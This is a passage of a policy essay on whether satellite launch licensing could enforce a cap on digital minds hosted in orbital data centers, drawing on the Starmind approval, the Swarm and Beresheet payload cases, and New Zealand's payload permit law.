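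The debris condition gives the government more control than it might seem. In its March filing, SpaceX described a representative constellation of 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometers. If the plan is still similar, nearly every satellite would be in one of the four bands for which SpaceX must return to the FCC. The approval for "up to one million" is therefore closer to an approval for the first part, with a second decision to come. That decision will be about dead satellites, but an official who wanted to use it to limit digital minds would need a new law.

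### The concerns that fell outside the FCC's jurisdiction

Smith reports that the FCC ruled that any effects on the environment or on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. A few weeks earlier, the FCC had prepared for the environmental part of this ruling by voting to exempt satellite licensing from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), as reported in SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026), published on October 1. NEPA is also the main law that the FAA wants to remove from launch licensing.

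SpaceX's argument on this point matters for the design of a cap. In March, the company told the FCC that the act does not cover activities whose effects are wholly outside the United States, and that satellites in orbit are plainly such activities. It added that the FCC did not need to review the effects of launches because the FAA and other agencies already did so carefully under the same act. Four months later, the FAA proposed to stop reviewing them. If that proposal becomes final, each agency will have a respectable reason to leave the review to another, and none will do it. The American Astronomical Society complained of this gap when it asked the FCC to consider telescopes "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could.

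The same legal gap would apply to digital minds, because a satellite's software has no obvious effect on the radio spectrum, debris or anything on American soil. The argument that kept environmental review out of orbit could also keep out a domestic population cap, unless Congress, which has jurisdiction over American-registered satellites, expressly extended the cap to them.

The FCC's authority over a data center in orbit is also narrower than the size of the approval suggests. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* says such satellites raise questions about how far the agency can regulate activities that are not mainly about radio. The FCC doesn't license lasers, but Starmind needs an FCC license for a radio that SpaceX hopes to use rarely. An operator that left out the radio might not need the FCC at all, though it would have no way to rescue a satellite whose laser link had failed.

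### Whether anyone asked what the computers would run

The officials knew that they were approving computers for AI. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* reports that Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman, called the satellites "orbital compute modules" in his announcement. Telecompaper's *SpaceX wins FCC approval for data centre constellation in space* reports that they are meant to process large volumes of data to meet the demand for AI computing. Computing hardware could be hard to recognize on a small satellite that nobody has described honestly, but here the applicant advertised it.

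The FCC knew this but apparently did not ask what kind of AI the satellites would host. The headings under which SpaceX answered its critics cover orbits, launch windows, debris, interference, astronomy, the atmosphere and requests for waivers. None concerns software, customers or kinds of AI. Members of the public also sent many informal comments, so somebody may have raised the question, but SpaceX evidently did not think it needed an answer. The Secure World Foundation, a think tank on the sustainable use of space, came closest by referring to novel "governance considerations", but the review it then requested would have covered spectrum, launches, reentries and dark skies.

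The FCC doesn't deserve much blame for this, since officials don't ask the owner of a new data center in Texas how many minds it will hold either. But the case shows how objections reach a regulator. Amazon and Viasat paid lawyers to study SpaceX's plans because they had a business interest in finding fault, and astronomers wanted to protect their telescopes. No organization exists to file a petition for the minds a satellite might host, and the people who would suffer from an excess of digital voters or workers don't yet know they would be harmed.

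A cap could change this if it made permission to run minds scarce and valuable. Suppose a government issued a fixed number of tradable permits to run instances. If SpaceX's satellites could run ten times as many instances as its permits allowed, Amazon would have a strong reason to notice, and Amazon's lawyers would probably ask what the computers were running before any official did.

### From one chip to one mind

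The number of minds a rocket could carry depends on which resource runs out first. Two reasonable ways of counting give answers that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

One way to count is by processing speed. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough to perform a human brain's tasks, given the right software. An H100 does about that many at the precision common in AI, so by this count Starcloud-1 had the hardware for one mind. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain. Values of 10<sup>13</sup> or 10<sup>17</sup> would also be defensible, and the same chip could then serve a hundred minds or one hundredth of a mind. His estimate is also only for matching the brain's abilities, which may take a different amount of computing than having experiences.

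The other way is to count by memory. A human brain has very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If an emulation stores one byte for each, it needs 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory:

100,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 1,250 chips

By this count, one mind would need 1,250 satellites like Starcloud-1, weighing 75 tonnes together. A Falcon 9 that lands its booster can lift about 17 tonnes to a low orbit, so launching them would take five flights by weight alone. It would probably take more, because small satellites fill a rocket's space before they reach its weight limit. Starship could launch them all at once if it carries the 100 tonnes that SpaceX intends. Putting many chips on each satellite would reduce both the number of satellites and their total weight, since the chips could share a frame, thrusters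 and radios.

The memory estimate may well be too high for the minds that a government would most want to limit. Someone who wanted a bloc of loyal voters would make near-identical copies of one digital mind, and those copies could share most of their memory, with separate storage only for what each had learned since it was copied. Language models already work in a similar way, since one stored copy can answer many users at once. By Carlsmith's estimate, the 1,250 chips are fast enough for 1,250 minds, so if memory limits the number to one, sharing memory would raise it, possibly by a factor of hundreds.

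Minds not modeled on a brain could also be smaller. An AI system with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 350 of them could hold the 100 terabytes.

An owner could even run the large emulation on a single chip by keeping the synapses on ordinary storage drives. If the chip had to read every synapse once per simulated second, at 10 gigabytes a second, each simulated second would take nearly three hours. Such a mind would be useless as a worker, though its maker might not care, and it would still count against a cap as a running instance.

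### From one mind to a population

For larger estimates, electric power is a better guide than the weight of one experimental satellite. The research group Forethought estimates that 145 Starship launches a year could carry about 0.5 gigawatts of computing. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, uses a more generous figure of 100 kilowatts per ton. Introl, a data center contractor, reports that SpaceX's FCC filing uses the same ratio, so a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts, or about a fifth of current US electricity consumption.

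These two estimates differ by a factor of about three, which is fairly close by the standards of the subject. If each Starship carries 100 tonnes, 145 launches would lift 14,500 tonnes, or 1.45 gigawatts at Musk's ratio. Forethought's lower figure works out to about 34 kilowatts per tonne.

An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of its server adds to that. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Forethought's estimate implies 41 kilograms of satellite per chip and Musk's implies 14. Starcloud-1, the only H100 satellite described here, needed 60. Musk's figure would be a large improvement on that, although a first experiment is a poor guide to a mass-produced design.

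| Amount launched | Computing power | Chips at 1.4 kW each | Minds, counted by speed | Minds, counted by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Starship, Forethought's estimate | 3.4 MW | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2 |
| One Starship, Musk's ratio | 10 MW | 7,100 | 7,100 | 6 |
| 145 Starships, Forethought's estimate | 0.5 GW | 360,000 | 360,000 | Under 300 |
| 145 Starships, Musk's ratio | 1.45 GW | 1 million | 1 million | 830 |
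| One million tonnes, Musk's ratio | 100 GW | 71 million | 71 million | 57,000 |

A full year of Starship launches might therefore add as many minds to orbit as a city has people, or only as many as an apartment building has. While a government is this unsure how many minds its licensed hardware could hold, it could not sensibly cap their number in the hundreds of thousands. It would do better to limit chips or power, which officials can measure, and to revise its estimate of minds per chip as the science improves.

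A large population is the easier of the two to stop at launch because, by either count, it needs many rockets, a great deal of money, and solar panels that nobody could mistake for a camera satellite's. At Forethought's density, a million minds by the speed count would take about 400 Starship launches, which is too many to keep secret.

A few minds are much harder to stop. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right and memory is not the obstacle, one mind fits in 60 kilograms, and a company could plausibly say it needed the chip to map crops or relay messages. To stop it, reviewers would have to inspect every small satellite and ask what every capable processor is for. If the memory count is right, even a few minds would be conspicuous, at least until chips have more memory. I would not advise legislators to rely on that, because the count depends on how cleverly someone writes the software.

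But size doesn't show what the computers will be used for, and the owner could load the minds after approval, as with Harbor-1. To keep a population that large out of orbit through launch licenses alone, a government would have to refuse orbital data centers in general or approve only as many as it was willing to see filled with minds.

### The Starship launch limit

The figure of 145 Starship launches a year comes from environmental approvals. By early 2026, federal agencies had cleared SpaceX to launch Starship up to 25 times a year from its base in Texas, and up to 44 and 76 times a year from two launch complexes in Florida. The agencies set these limits after studying factors such as noise, wildlife and air traffic, but the limits restrict orbital computing more than any American rule about AI does.

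They restrict Starmind severely. In the two years before the last FCC deadline, SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year. With 145 launches a year, each Starship would have to carry more than 1,700 of them. At 100 tonnes a launch, each satellite could weigh no more than 58 kilograms, slightly less than Starcloud-1. But *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the length of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 meters. SpaceX will therefore need far more launches, a far larger rocket or far fewer satellites.

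More launches are the most likely of these, given the direction of policy. Launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each, which is also the national target for 2035 that Novelly reports. If the FAA drops environmental review from launch licensing, the legal basis for the present limits will weaken, and a government that relied on them to slow the growth of computing in orbit would need to set a limit of its own. A yearly ceiling on the computing power each company may launch would be simple to write and fairly simple to check, because the solar panels that power the computers are hard to hide.

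### What it costs to compute in orbit

Whether anyone wants to break such a ceiling will depend on launch prices. A Google team designing orbital data centers under the name Project Suncatcher estimated in 2025 that at about $200 a kilogram, launching a satellite, with the cost spread over its working life, would cost roughly as much as buying electricity for the same computers on the ground. The team thought that prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s. When SpaceX bought Musk's AI company in February 2026, he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years.

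Today a customer on a SpaceX rideshare pays around $7,000 a kilogram. At that price, launching a satellite as heavy as Starcloud-1 costs about $420,000 and puts up one chip that sells for perhaps $30,000. At $200 a kilogram, the launch would cost $12,000, or $2,800 using Musk's figure of 14 kilograms per chip.

Even cheap launches may not make orbital data centers economical. Most of the cost of an AI data center goes to chips, which cost the same wherever they run, and electricity is a modest part. Technicians also can't go to a failed satellite to replace a part. Cooling is harder than people tend to assume. A satellite needs no water, but in a vacuum it can lose heat only by radiating it away, and at 60°C a square meter of radiator gives off at most about 1.4 kilowatts from both sides combined. Each chip would therefore need about a square meter of radiator in addition to its solar panels.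 Space Coast Daily's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* (2026) relays the companies' claim that orbit would reduce operating and maintenance costs, but only a working constellation can show whether it would.

Someone who wants to run a forbidden mind, by contrast, compares orbit with the other hiding places that remain, and many companies and some individuals could afford $420,000. By the memory count, launching 75 tonnes at the rideshare price would cost about $525 million, which only governments and the richest companies could consider. High prices therefore already do much to keep populations out of orbit, but little to keep out a single small satellite. If prices fall to $200 a kilogram, launching the 75 tonnes will cost $15 million, and a launch control would have to provide the protection that high prices used to give.

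### SpaceX as launch company and customer

Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026) reports that SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on February 2, 2026. SpaceX had applied to the FCC three days earlier. The company now trains AI systems, builds satellites to run them on, launches those satellites and owns the Starlink network that would carry their data to the ground. It also launches most of other operators' satellites. A government that wanted to control mind-hosting compute at launch would therefore rely on the company with the most to gain from launching it.

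This concentration arguably helps. A government could cover more than four fifths of the mass that reaches orbit by writing rules for one company and posting inspectors at a handful of launch sites. SpaceX needs launch licenses every year, FCC approval for most of Starmind, and federal contracts, so it is unlikely to risk them for one suspicious customer. Its engineers know what a computing satellite looks like, and if they inspected the payload, a rideshare customer would struggle to pass off a rack of AI chips as a camera. SpaceX would also benefit from keeping a rival's unlicensed computers on the ground.

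All of these advantages apply best when a launch company carries other people's satellites. The company and its customer then have to agree on what is being launched, and either can refuse to proceed or disclose what it knows. With Starmind, the government would lose that private check and would have to replace it with its own inspectors.

Refusing SpaceX would also hurt the government. SpaceX reminded the FCC that it is the primary company carrying private and government astronauts to space. A threat to suspend its licenses over a few thousand excess minds would not be very credible if carrying it out left NASA without its usual way of getting astronauts to space. The company also resists regulators' authority in principle. It told the FCC that the agency would have no jurisdiction to set rules on satellite brightness, even while promising to make its satellites dim.

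The Starmind case gives some reason to doubt that officials would enforce a cap. Five days after Amazon petitioned against the application, Carr wrote publicly that Amazon should worry about its own late satellites instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands. SpaceX quoted the remark in its defense. Carr may have been right about Amazon's delays, and the FCC did impose deadlines that SpaceX had asked to avoid. Still, he criticized one side for objecting while the agency he led was deciding the case. A company that exceeded a cap would want its regulator to view rivals' complaints the same way.

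SpaceX could also use a cap against its competitors. If the law required launch companies to refuse mind-hosting compute without a certificate, SpaceX could apply the rule strictly to competitors and leniently to itself. Smith notes that the Secure World Foundation's list of planned orbital data centers includes nine companies, five of them American. Those without their own rockets might depend on SpaceX for launches. They would have good reason to look abroad, and every customer SpaceX drove to a foreign rocket would escape American launch controls.

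On balance, having one dominant launch company makes it easier for a government to control every company except that one. The exception matters because SpaceX does more than sell launches. Even a tenth of its planned Starmind satellites could hold most of the computing hardware in orbit. To enforce a cap, a government would need inspectors who did not depend on SpaceX's own reports and who had access to its satellite factory as well as its launch pads. It would be wise to set this up before the first 100,000 satellites are due in 2035, while the government can still refuse a launch without cutting off a service people rely on.

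## Two launches with unapproved or undeclared payloads

In January 2018, an Indian rocket put four American satellites into orbit a month after the FCC had refused to license them. In February 2019, a Falcon 9 launched an Israeli lunar lander that apparently carried thousands of undeclared dried animals. Neither payload did any known harm. A government that used launch paperwork to keep mind-hosting computers on the ground would depend on much the same forms and kinds of company that failed to stop these two payloads.

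### How Swarm's satellites got onto the rocket

Swarm Technologies, a California startup, planned a network of very small satellites to connect sensors in remote places. In April 2017 it asked the FCC for an experimental license to fly four prototypes called SpaceBEEs. Each measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimeters, about a quarter the size of a standard cubesat. The FCC refused in December because the US military's tracking network could not reliably track satellites that thin. Swarm had offered to add radar reflectors, but only a small part of the network used the frequency band they worked in, according to Howell's *Four Cubesats Snuck into Orbit Without Regulatory Approval, FCC Says* (2018).

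The satellites were probably on their way to the rocket when the refusal arrived. Swarm had hired Spaceflight, a Seattle launch broker, which had booked 19 satellites with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, according to Geospatial World. Swarm had hoped to fly in September 2017, but an Indian launch failure in August delayed the flight until January 12. Swarm Technologies' *SWARM Orbital Debris Assessment Report* (2018) puts delivery to Spaceflight one month before launch, around the time of the refusal.

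Sara Spangelo, Swarm's chief executive, later called the launch a mistake. In an interview for Nextgov's *Launching Rogue Satellites Into Space Was a ‘Mistake’* (2018), she was asked why she had not stopped it and said that other companies had received their licenses after launching. The FCC did not confirm this before the article appeared. Late approvals were common, though. ThePrint's *How ISRO ended up launching 4 US satellites without safety approvals* quotes a director of Spire Global, another satellite company, who had seen the FCC approve satellites that were already on the launch pad. If licenses often arrive that late, a broker will assume that a missing one is on its way.

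### Who could have stopped the launch

Swarm was responsible for getting the license, but several others could have noticed that it had none. The FCC had refused Swarm's application, which named the Indian rocket. Spaceflight told GeekWire that it had not known of the refusal. The Commerce Department would have had to permit the export of the satellites. It decides separately from the FCC, so it could have approved the export before the FCC refused the license, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The FAA had no payload review to conduct, because the rocket was Indian and launched from India.

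Spaceflight relied on its customers' honesty. Curt Blake, the president of its launch business, said he had always assumed that people without approval wouldn't launch, and thought of this as "a self-regulation function". Antrix relied on its contract, which made the customer responsible for every permit. In a statement carried by The Quint (2018), Antrix called the missing license an internal matter of the United States.

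As a launching state, India would have shared liability for any damage, so its government had a reason to check. Quartz could not establish what review, if any, Antrix or the space agency had carried out. Either could have asked the International Telecommunication Union whether the United States had filed notice of the satellites' radio frequencies, which only a government can do. A union spokesperson confirmed to Quartz that it had received no such notice.

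A satellite consultant told Quartz that on a typical launch "everything was quadruple checked by all parties". On this launch, each party seems to have assumed that an earlier one had checked.

### How the FCC found out, and what changed

Amateur satellite watchers noticed the SpaceBEEs first. The Indian launch brochure attributed them only to "USA" and showed a pixelated picture. Gunter Krebs, a German software engineer who runs a satellite website, recognized the picture from Swarm's regulatory filings, and the astronomer Jonathan McDowell also guessed the owner. In February the FCC, unaware of the launch, granted Swarm a license for a larger design. It suspended that license in March, about eight weeks after the launch. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted what it had done only after the agency discovered it.

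Swarm was easy to identify because it had applied for permission, and a hobbyist recognized the drawings in its public file. A company that never applied would leave no such drawings.

In December 2018 Swarm settled the case by admitting the violations, paying $900,000 and accepting a five-year compliance plan. Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, doubted in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* that the penalty would deter anyone, but he thought the bad press might. He was probably right about the penalty. Fortune (2019) reported the next month that Swarm had raised $25 million, so the penalty was less than 4 percent of one funding round.

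The reporting duties in the settlement would be more useful for enforcing a cap. For three years, Swarm had to notify the FCC soon after it booked a launch, when it shipped the satellites, when workers installed them on the rocket, and around liftoff, according to Behind the Black's *FCC fines company $900K for unapproved satellite launch*. If the same rule had applied to every American satellite owner in 2017, the FCC would have had about a month to object after learning that satellites it had just refused to approve were going to India.

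The FCC did not extend these duties to the whole industry. It warned satellite operators and launch companies in April 2018 and later introduced a faster license for small satellites. *FCC Adopts New Rules for Small Satellite Licensing*, by the law firm Wiley, lists the conditions, including limits of ten satellites per license and 180 kilograms per satellite, three times the weight of Starcloud-1.

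Launch companies and brokers changed more on their own initiative. Rocket Lab, which was due to carry Swarm's next satellites, said it would not launch any spacecraft without the necessary licenses. Antrix asked its American customers to check with the FCC before shipping satellites to India, which still left the checking to them. Spaceflight said it would review its procedures. In December 2018 it arranged a Falcon 9 flight with 64 small satellites, and one customer could not show that it had a proper license. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) reported that Spaceflight sealed that customer's satellite inside its dispenser, the box that releases it in orbit, so it went to space but was never released. This would also work on a computer, which could not run for long without sunlight.

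Most of what went wrong with Swarm would be easy to fix, because a government had already examined the satellites and refused to approve them, and India only needed to be told. The analysis on Mondaq proposes an international database where brokers and launch companies could look up the status of every license application. For a population cap, the database could also show who held a certificate to launch mind-hosting compute. But a launch company would look for the certificate only if it knew it was carrying such a computer.

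### The animals on Beresheet

Beresheet, a lunar lander built by the Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon on April 11, 2019. It carried an archive of human knowledge supplied by the Arch Mission Foundation of Los Angeles. That August, the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also held human DNA and thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years in a dormant state.

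Spivack and an engineer had decided to add the tardigrades a few weeks before the archive was due at SpaceIL. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. He explained that space agencies dislike last-minute changes. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* cautions that his story kept changing, so even the claim that the animals were aboard depends on his word.

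The FAA had reviewed Beresheet because it flew on an American rocket. A former FAA lawyer obtained the agency's decision through a freedom of information request and discussed it in Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*. SpaceIL had declared its hazardous materials and its plan to land, send back pictures and measure magnetism. The decision does not mention tardigrades. The FAA intended to monitor SpaceIL's measures against contaminating the Moon, but finding microscopic animals inside a finished archive would have required taking it apart.

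The timing also made the reviewers' job harder. The FAA's letter is dated July 30, 2018, almost seven months before launch. The rules required SpaceIL to report later changes, but SpaceIL did not know about this one.

The FAA's form at the time had eight items, and none covered equipment that other organizations had put on board. The current form covers hosted payloads and composition, which would help reveal an undeclared box. But mission officials knew about the archive and had approved it, and only its contents were secret.

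Even full disclosure might not have stopped the tardigrades from being launched. The former FAA lawyer doubts that the agency has any authority to protect other worlds from microbes, and TechSpot notes that international guidelines do not forbid sending biological material to the Moon. The Space Review argues that the decision still belonged to the authorities, and that Spivack kept them from making it.

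Punishing anyone for the undeclared tardigrades would have been difficult. A launch license application must carry a signed statement that it is true, complete and accurate, and lying to the government can bring up to five years in prison, but only if the person knows the statement is false. SpaceX and SpaceIL apparently did not know about the tardigrades, and the people who did had apparently told the FAA nothing. No public penalty seems to have followed. A cap that relied on declarations would therefore need to make each supplier of a major part sign a statement of what the part contains.

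A shared database of refusals would not have caught the tardigrades, because no one had refused them. To catch an undeclared payload, a government has to examine the hardware or hear from someone who helped build it.

### How a rideshare is put together today

Rideshares have grown since Spaceflight sealed that dispenser. Transporter-17, a SpaceX rideshare in July 2026, carried 81 satellites. Exolaunch of Berlin handled 49 of them for 20 customers, according to Spaceflight Now's *Fire detectors, military tech demos, 3D printers among SpaceX rideshare payloads* (2026). Transporter-18 followed on October 1 with 130 payloads, according to Next Spaceflight, which lists a starting price of $350,000 for up to 50 kilograms.

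A customer buys a place on the rocket from SpaceX or from a firm such as Exolaunch, which also attaches the satellites to the devices that will release them. According to SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide*, the customer supplies hazard reports and computer models of the satellite's shape, structure and response to heat. SpaceX uses these to check that the satellite fits, survives the flight and doesn't endanger the rocket or the people near it. SpaceX also manages the satellite's installation at the launch site.

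In a typical contract, the satellite's owner promises the broker that it has every required permit and agrees to cover the broker's losses if that promise is false. The launch company certifies its license application to the FAA, relying on what owners and brokers have told it. Each signature makes someone liable for a false statement, but no one has to look inside the satellite before signing.

No public American rule appears to require anyone to open or X-ray a commercial satellite before launch. Launch staff handle satellites and may well notice one that doesn't match its drawings, but removing the panels could contaminate instruments or loosen parts that have already passed vibration tests. Many owners would also object to a competitor's staff studying their design.

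The labor needed for inspections would be manageable. If inspecting one satellite took one person two days, the 130 payloads on Transporter-18 would take 260 person-days, or about five weeks for a team of ten. It would make sense for inspectors to do most of the work in the factories, before the builders close the satellites, and then seal them. But Exolaunch's customers come from many countries, so American inspectors would need either permission to enter foreign factories or a rule barring unsealed satellites from launch.

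### Hiding processors inside a communications satellite

Swarm's method would not work for today's AI chips if the satellite had to be as small as a SpaceBEE. A SpaceBEE's largest face is 0.01 square meters, and covering it with solar cells that convert 30 percent of sunlight to electricity would produce about 4 watts. An H100 needs 1.7 square meters of such cells facing the Sun, plus more to power the rest of the computer and make up for time in Earth's shadow. A satellite like Starcloud-1 is therefore much harder to overlook, and its owner would have to explain why it needs so much power.

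A communications satellite has a reason to carry large panels for its radios, radiators to shed the radios' heat, and processors to route traffic. Such satellites already fly on rideshares. In January 2026, one rideshare launch carried ten laser-linked satellites weighing 300 kilograms each, according to New Space Economy.

Suppose a dishonest company builds a satellite of that weight with panels that supply 2 kilowatts. It truthfully declares that the radios can use nearly all of that power. But most of the Earth's surface is ocean, where the satellite has few customers and the radios are often idle. The company adds one H100, which weighs a few kilograms with its mounting, and runs it whenever there is spare power. If the chip hosts a digital mind, the company can pause the mind over Europe and resume it over the Atlantic, and the mind may not notice the gap.

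From the outside, the satellite would look like one with a properly declared payload. Its weight would be within the normal range, and its thermal model might show the chip only as a warm box labeled "processor". If an engineer asked what the box did, the company could plausibly say it routed traffic. To catch the company, an inspector would probably have to open the satellite and recognize the chip, or compare the power each part could draw with the work it was supposed to do.

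A thousand satellites with one hidden chip each would have enough processing speed for a thousand minds, by the previous section's estimate, but not enough memory for even one, which would need 1,250 chips. Chips on separate satellites would also exchange data far more slowly than chips in one server. Hidden hardware is therefore better suited to small minds that fit on a single chip.

It would also be hard to keep such a project secret. Two people could slip tardigrades into an archive, but wiring and cooling extra chips in a thousand satellites would involve dozens of engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. A government that caps computing hardware should pay well for such reports, which would probably reveal more hidden chips than reviewing forms would. Reports would be less useful against a single satellite built by a few loyal people.

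### Whether Swarm was unusually easy to punish

Swarm's close ties to the United States limit what its case shows about the system, even though the company was caught within two months, paid a penalty and then followed the rules. Its founders lived in California. NASA, the US Navy and the National Science Foundation had funded it, and it was working with a San Francisco investment firm, according to Quartz's *The first illegal satellite launch came with a $900,000 penalty*. Its satellites communicated with ground stations in Georgia, as Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019) explains. Most importantly, Swarm needed more licenses to sell its service in the United States, and the FCC's most effective move was to suspend the next one.

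A foreign company with foreign investors, ground stations and customers could have ignored the FCC. O'Rielly claimed authority over satellite companies "wishing to serve the U.S. market", which excludes companies that don't. Someone who wanted to run forbidden minds might not need customers in any country.

Many of the companies most able to put large computers in orbit are American or want American customers, and the threat of losing future licenses should restrain them about as well as it restrained Swarm. That threat would be less effective against an owner who needed only one launch. A penalty like Swarm's would roughly triple the $420,000 cost of launching a satellite as heavy as Starcloud-1, but a rich owner might be willing to pay it.

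The penalty also did not bring the SpaceBEEs down. The FCC first ordered Swarm to stop transmitting, then in August 2018 let the company contact the satellites again to collect tracking data, because satellites that did not transmit would have been more dangerous to others. They were expected to stay in orbit for several more years. If they had been hosting minds, an order to stop transmitting would not have stopped the minds from running.

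## New Zealand's payload permits and the rules of other launching countries

India launched Swarm's satellites without any clear sign that its government had checked them, whereas New Zealand law would have required a minister to review them first. Rocket Lab launches its small Electron rocket from Mahia, on the North Island. New Zealand's *Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act 2017* prohibits anyone from launching a payload from there, or paying someone else to, without a payload permit. One permit can cover several satellites of the same type.

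The permit is broader than the American payload review in two ways. It covers the payload's operation in space as well as its launch, so the minister still has authority over the payload once it is in orbit. New Zealand's citizens, permanent residents and companies also need a similar permit to launch a payload from another country. A New Zealand company therefore can't avoid its own government's review by launching on an Indian rocket, the way an American company can.

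Electron can lift about 300 kilograms, so the 17 flights from Mahia in 2025 could have carried at most about 5.1 tonnes in total, the mass of 85 Starcloud-1 satellites. New Zealand therefore could not launch a large population of digital minds, though it might launch a few. Its law matters more as a model, because it explicitly lets officials consider a payload's purpose.

### The minister's tests

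The Minister for Space may grant a permit only if the applicant will take reasonable steps to operate the payload safely, has a plan to limit debris, and meets any further requirements in regulations. The operation must also be consistent with New Zealand's international obligations. Even then, the minister may refuse a permit if not satisfied that the operation is in the national interest. The factors listed in the Act include economic benefits, risks to security, safety and international relations, whether conditions could reduce those risks, and "any other matters that the Minister considers relevant".

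The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which houses the New Zealand Space Agency, defends this vagueness in *National interest considerations*, explaining that the Act leaves the national interest undefined so that ministers can respond to new risks. A New Zealand minister could refuse Harbor-1, the imaginary satellite full of unlicensed minds, a permit because the launch went against the country's values. The FAA could not refuse a launch for that reason. A court could still ask whether the minister had acted reasonably, but the government would not have to prove that the minds endangered anyone.

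Section 50 of the Act may be even more useful for enforcing a cap. It lets the minister ask applicants for any information needed for the decision, and refuse a permit if officials can't verify the answer. If the owner of Harbor-1 promised that it would run no unlicensed minds, but officials had no way to check, the minister could refuse the permit for that reason alone.

Enforcement officers may enter places that hold a payload, inspect or seize it, and test it at the permit holder's expense. Launching without a permit or breaking a permit condition can bring a year in prison, or a fine of up to NZ$250,000 for a company, and a court may add up to three times the commercial gain. The Act also adds both offenses to New Zealand's older extradition treaties with countries that have joined the Liability Convention, so New Zealand might be able to extradite an owner who lives abroad. A company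 that lies to the minister faces a fine of at most NZ$50,000, plus any amount the court adds for commercial gain. That maximum fine is very small for a company that can afford a satellite.

The Act does not apply to New Zealand's Defence Force, a gap similar to the American exemption for government payloads. Foreign governments do need permits.

### Cabinet's principles and 156 permits

In 2019 the Cabinet told ministers how to interpret the national interest. It adopted principles of responsibility, sustainability and safety, and a fourth that space activities should reflect New Zealand's values and policies. According to the New Zealand Cabinet's *Approach to payload assessments under the Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act* (2019), it is not in the national interest to authorize payloads that:

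- contribute to nuclear weapons programs or capabilities;
- are meant to damage, disrupt or destroy someone else's spacecraft, or the ground systems that serve spacecraft;
- have the intended end use of supporting specific defense, security or intelligence operations that are contrary to government policy;
- have an intended end use that is likely to cause serious or irreversible harm to the environment.

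The Cabinet meant this list as a guide and expected some payloads would not fit it neatly. In 2023 it decided against a general ban on payloads with national security uses.

To apply the principles, officials write a summary of each payload's technical capability and intended end use. It includes the satellite's size, power supply, communications, propulsion and sensors. Other agencies use the summary to judge the risks, while the two intelligence agencies make their own assessment. Because the summary describes the power supply, an engineer could use it to roughly estimate how much computing the satellite could do.

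MBIE's *Payloads approved for launch* records 156 permits as of September 30, 2026. They went to 85 organizations: 57 companies, 22 academic institutions, five government bodies and one nonprofit. As of June 2024, no applicant had been refused on national interest grounds. MBIE's *Briefing for the Incoming Minister for Space* (April 2026) stated that officials had never recommended refusing a payload permit.

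Because no application has been refused, no applicant has tested the national interest ground by challenging a refusal. The review may still affect which payloads are launched, because companies with unsuitable payloads may not apply, and officials can ask for changes or propose conditions before the minister decides.

### Gunsmoke-J and the US Army's assurance

Gunsmoke-J, a small experimental US Army satellite, was the hardest public test of the principles. The NZ Herald, quoting US military documents, described it as a prototype for satellites that would collect targeting data "in direct support of Army combat operations". The Green Party argued that the military could use it to locate nuclear targets, which would break New Zealand's anti-nuclear law. Stuart Nash, the minister responsible, disagreed.

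Rocket Lab announced the launch on February 10, 2021. Officials had been assessing the satellite for at least three months, but Nash said he had not received an application, according to The Spinoff's *Stuart Nash on US military satellite launch in NZ* (2021). MBIE dates the permit to February 16. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst and former US defense analyst, said the announcement had made approval "a done deal" because refusal would now upset current and future customers. Rocket Lab replied that companies commonly announce missions before receiving permits. This is probably true, but a minister who decides weeks before a launch will find it harder to refuse.

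Officials relied on the Army for evidence about how the satellite would be used. They told Nash in a briefing that the Army had said it would not use Gunsmoke-J for operations and that the satellite would remain a demonstration for its whole life. They recommended only one special condition, that the Army report any accident. The Spinoff reported that Nash told parliament he was "unaware" of the satellite's "specific military capabilities". Kevin Clements, a disarmament scholar at Otago University, criticized him for relying on the Army alone for the information.

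The Army had some reason to keep its word, since it would want to launch from New Zealand again, but the owner of a satellite full of unlicensed minds might need only one launch. Peter Crabtree, then head of the Space Agency, wrote in 2019 that he was confident in the agency's ability to verify what applicants said. Although officials can verify a camera's resolution before launch, they have no way to confirm what the owner will do three years later.

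In a newer dispute, about customers, three New Zealanders asked the High Court in August 2026 to review permits for satellites belonging to BlackSky, an American imaging company. They say the satellites could supply Israel's military with targeting data for use in Gaza. The claim covers four launches approved by Judith Collins, then space minister, and 26 more satellite launches approved in April by her successor, Chris Penk, according to the Palestinian Solidarity Network Aotearoa's *Judicial review claim filed against government for approving launches of spy satellites* (2026).

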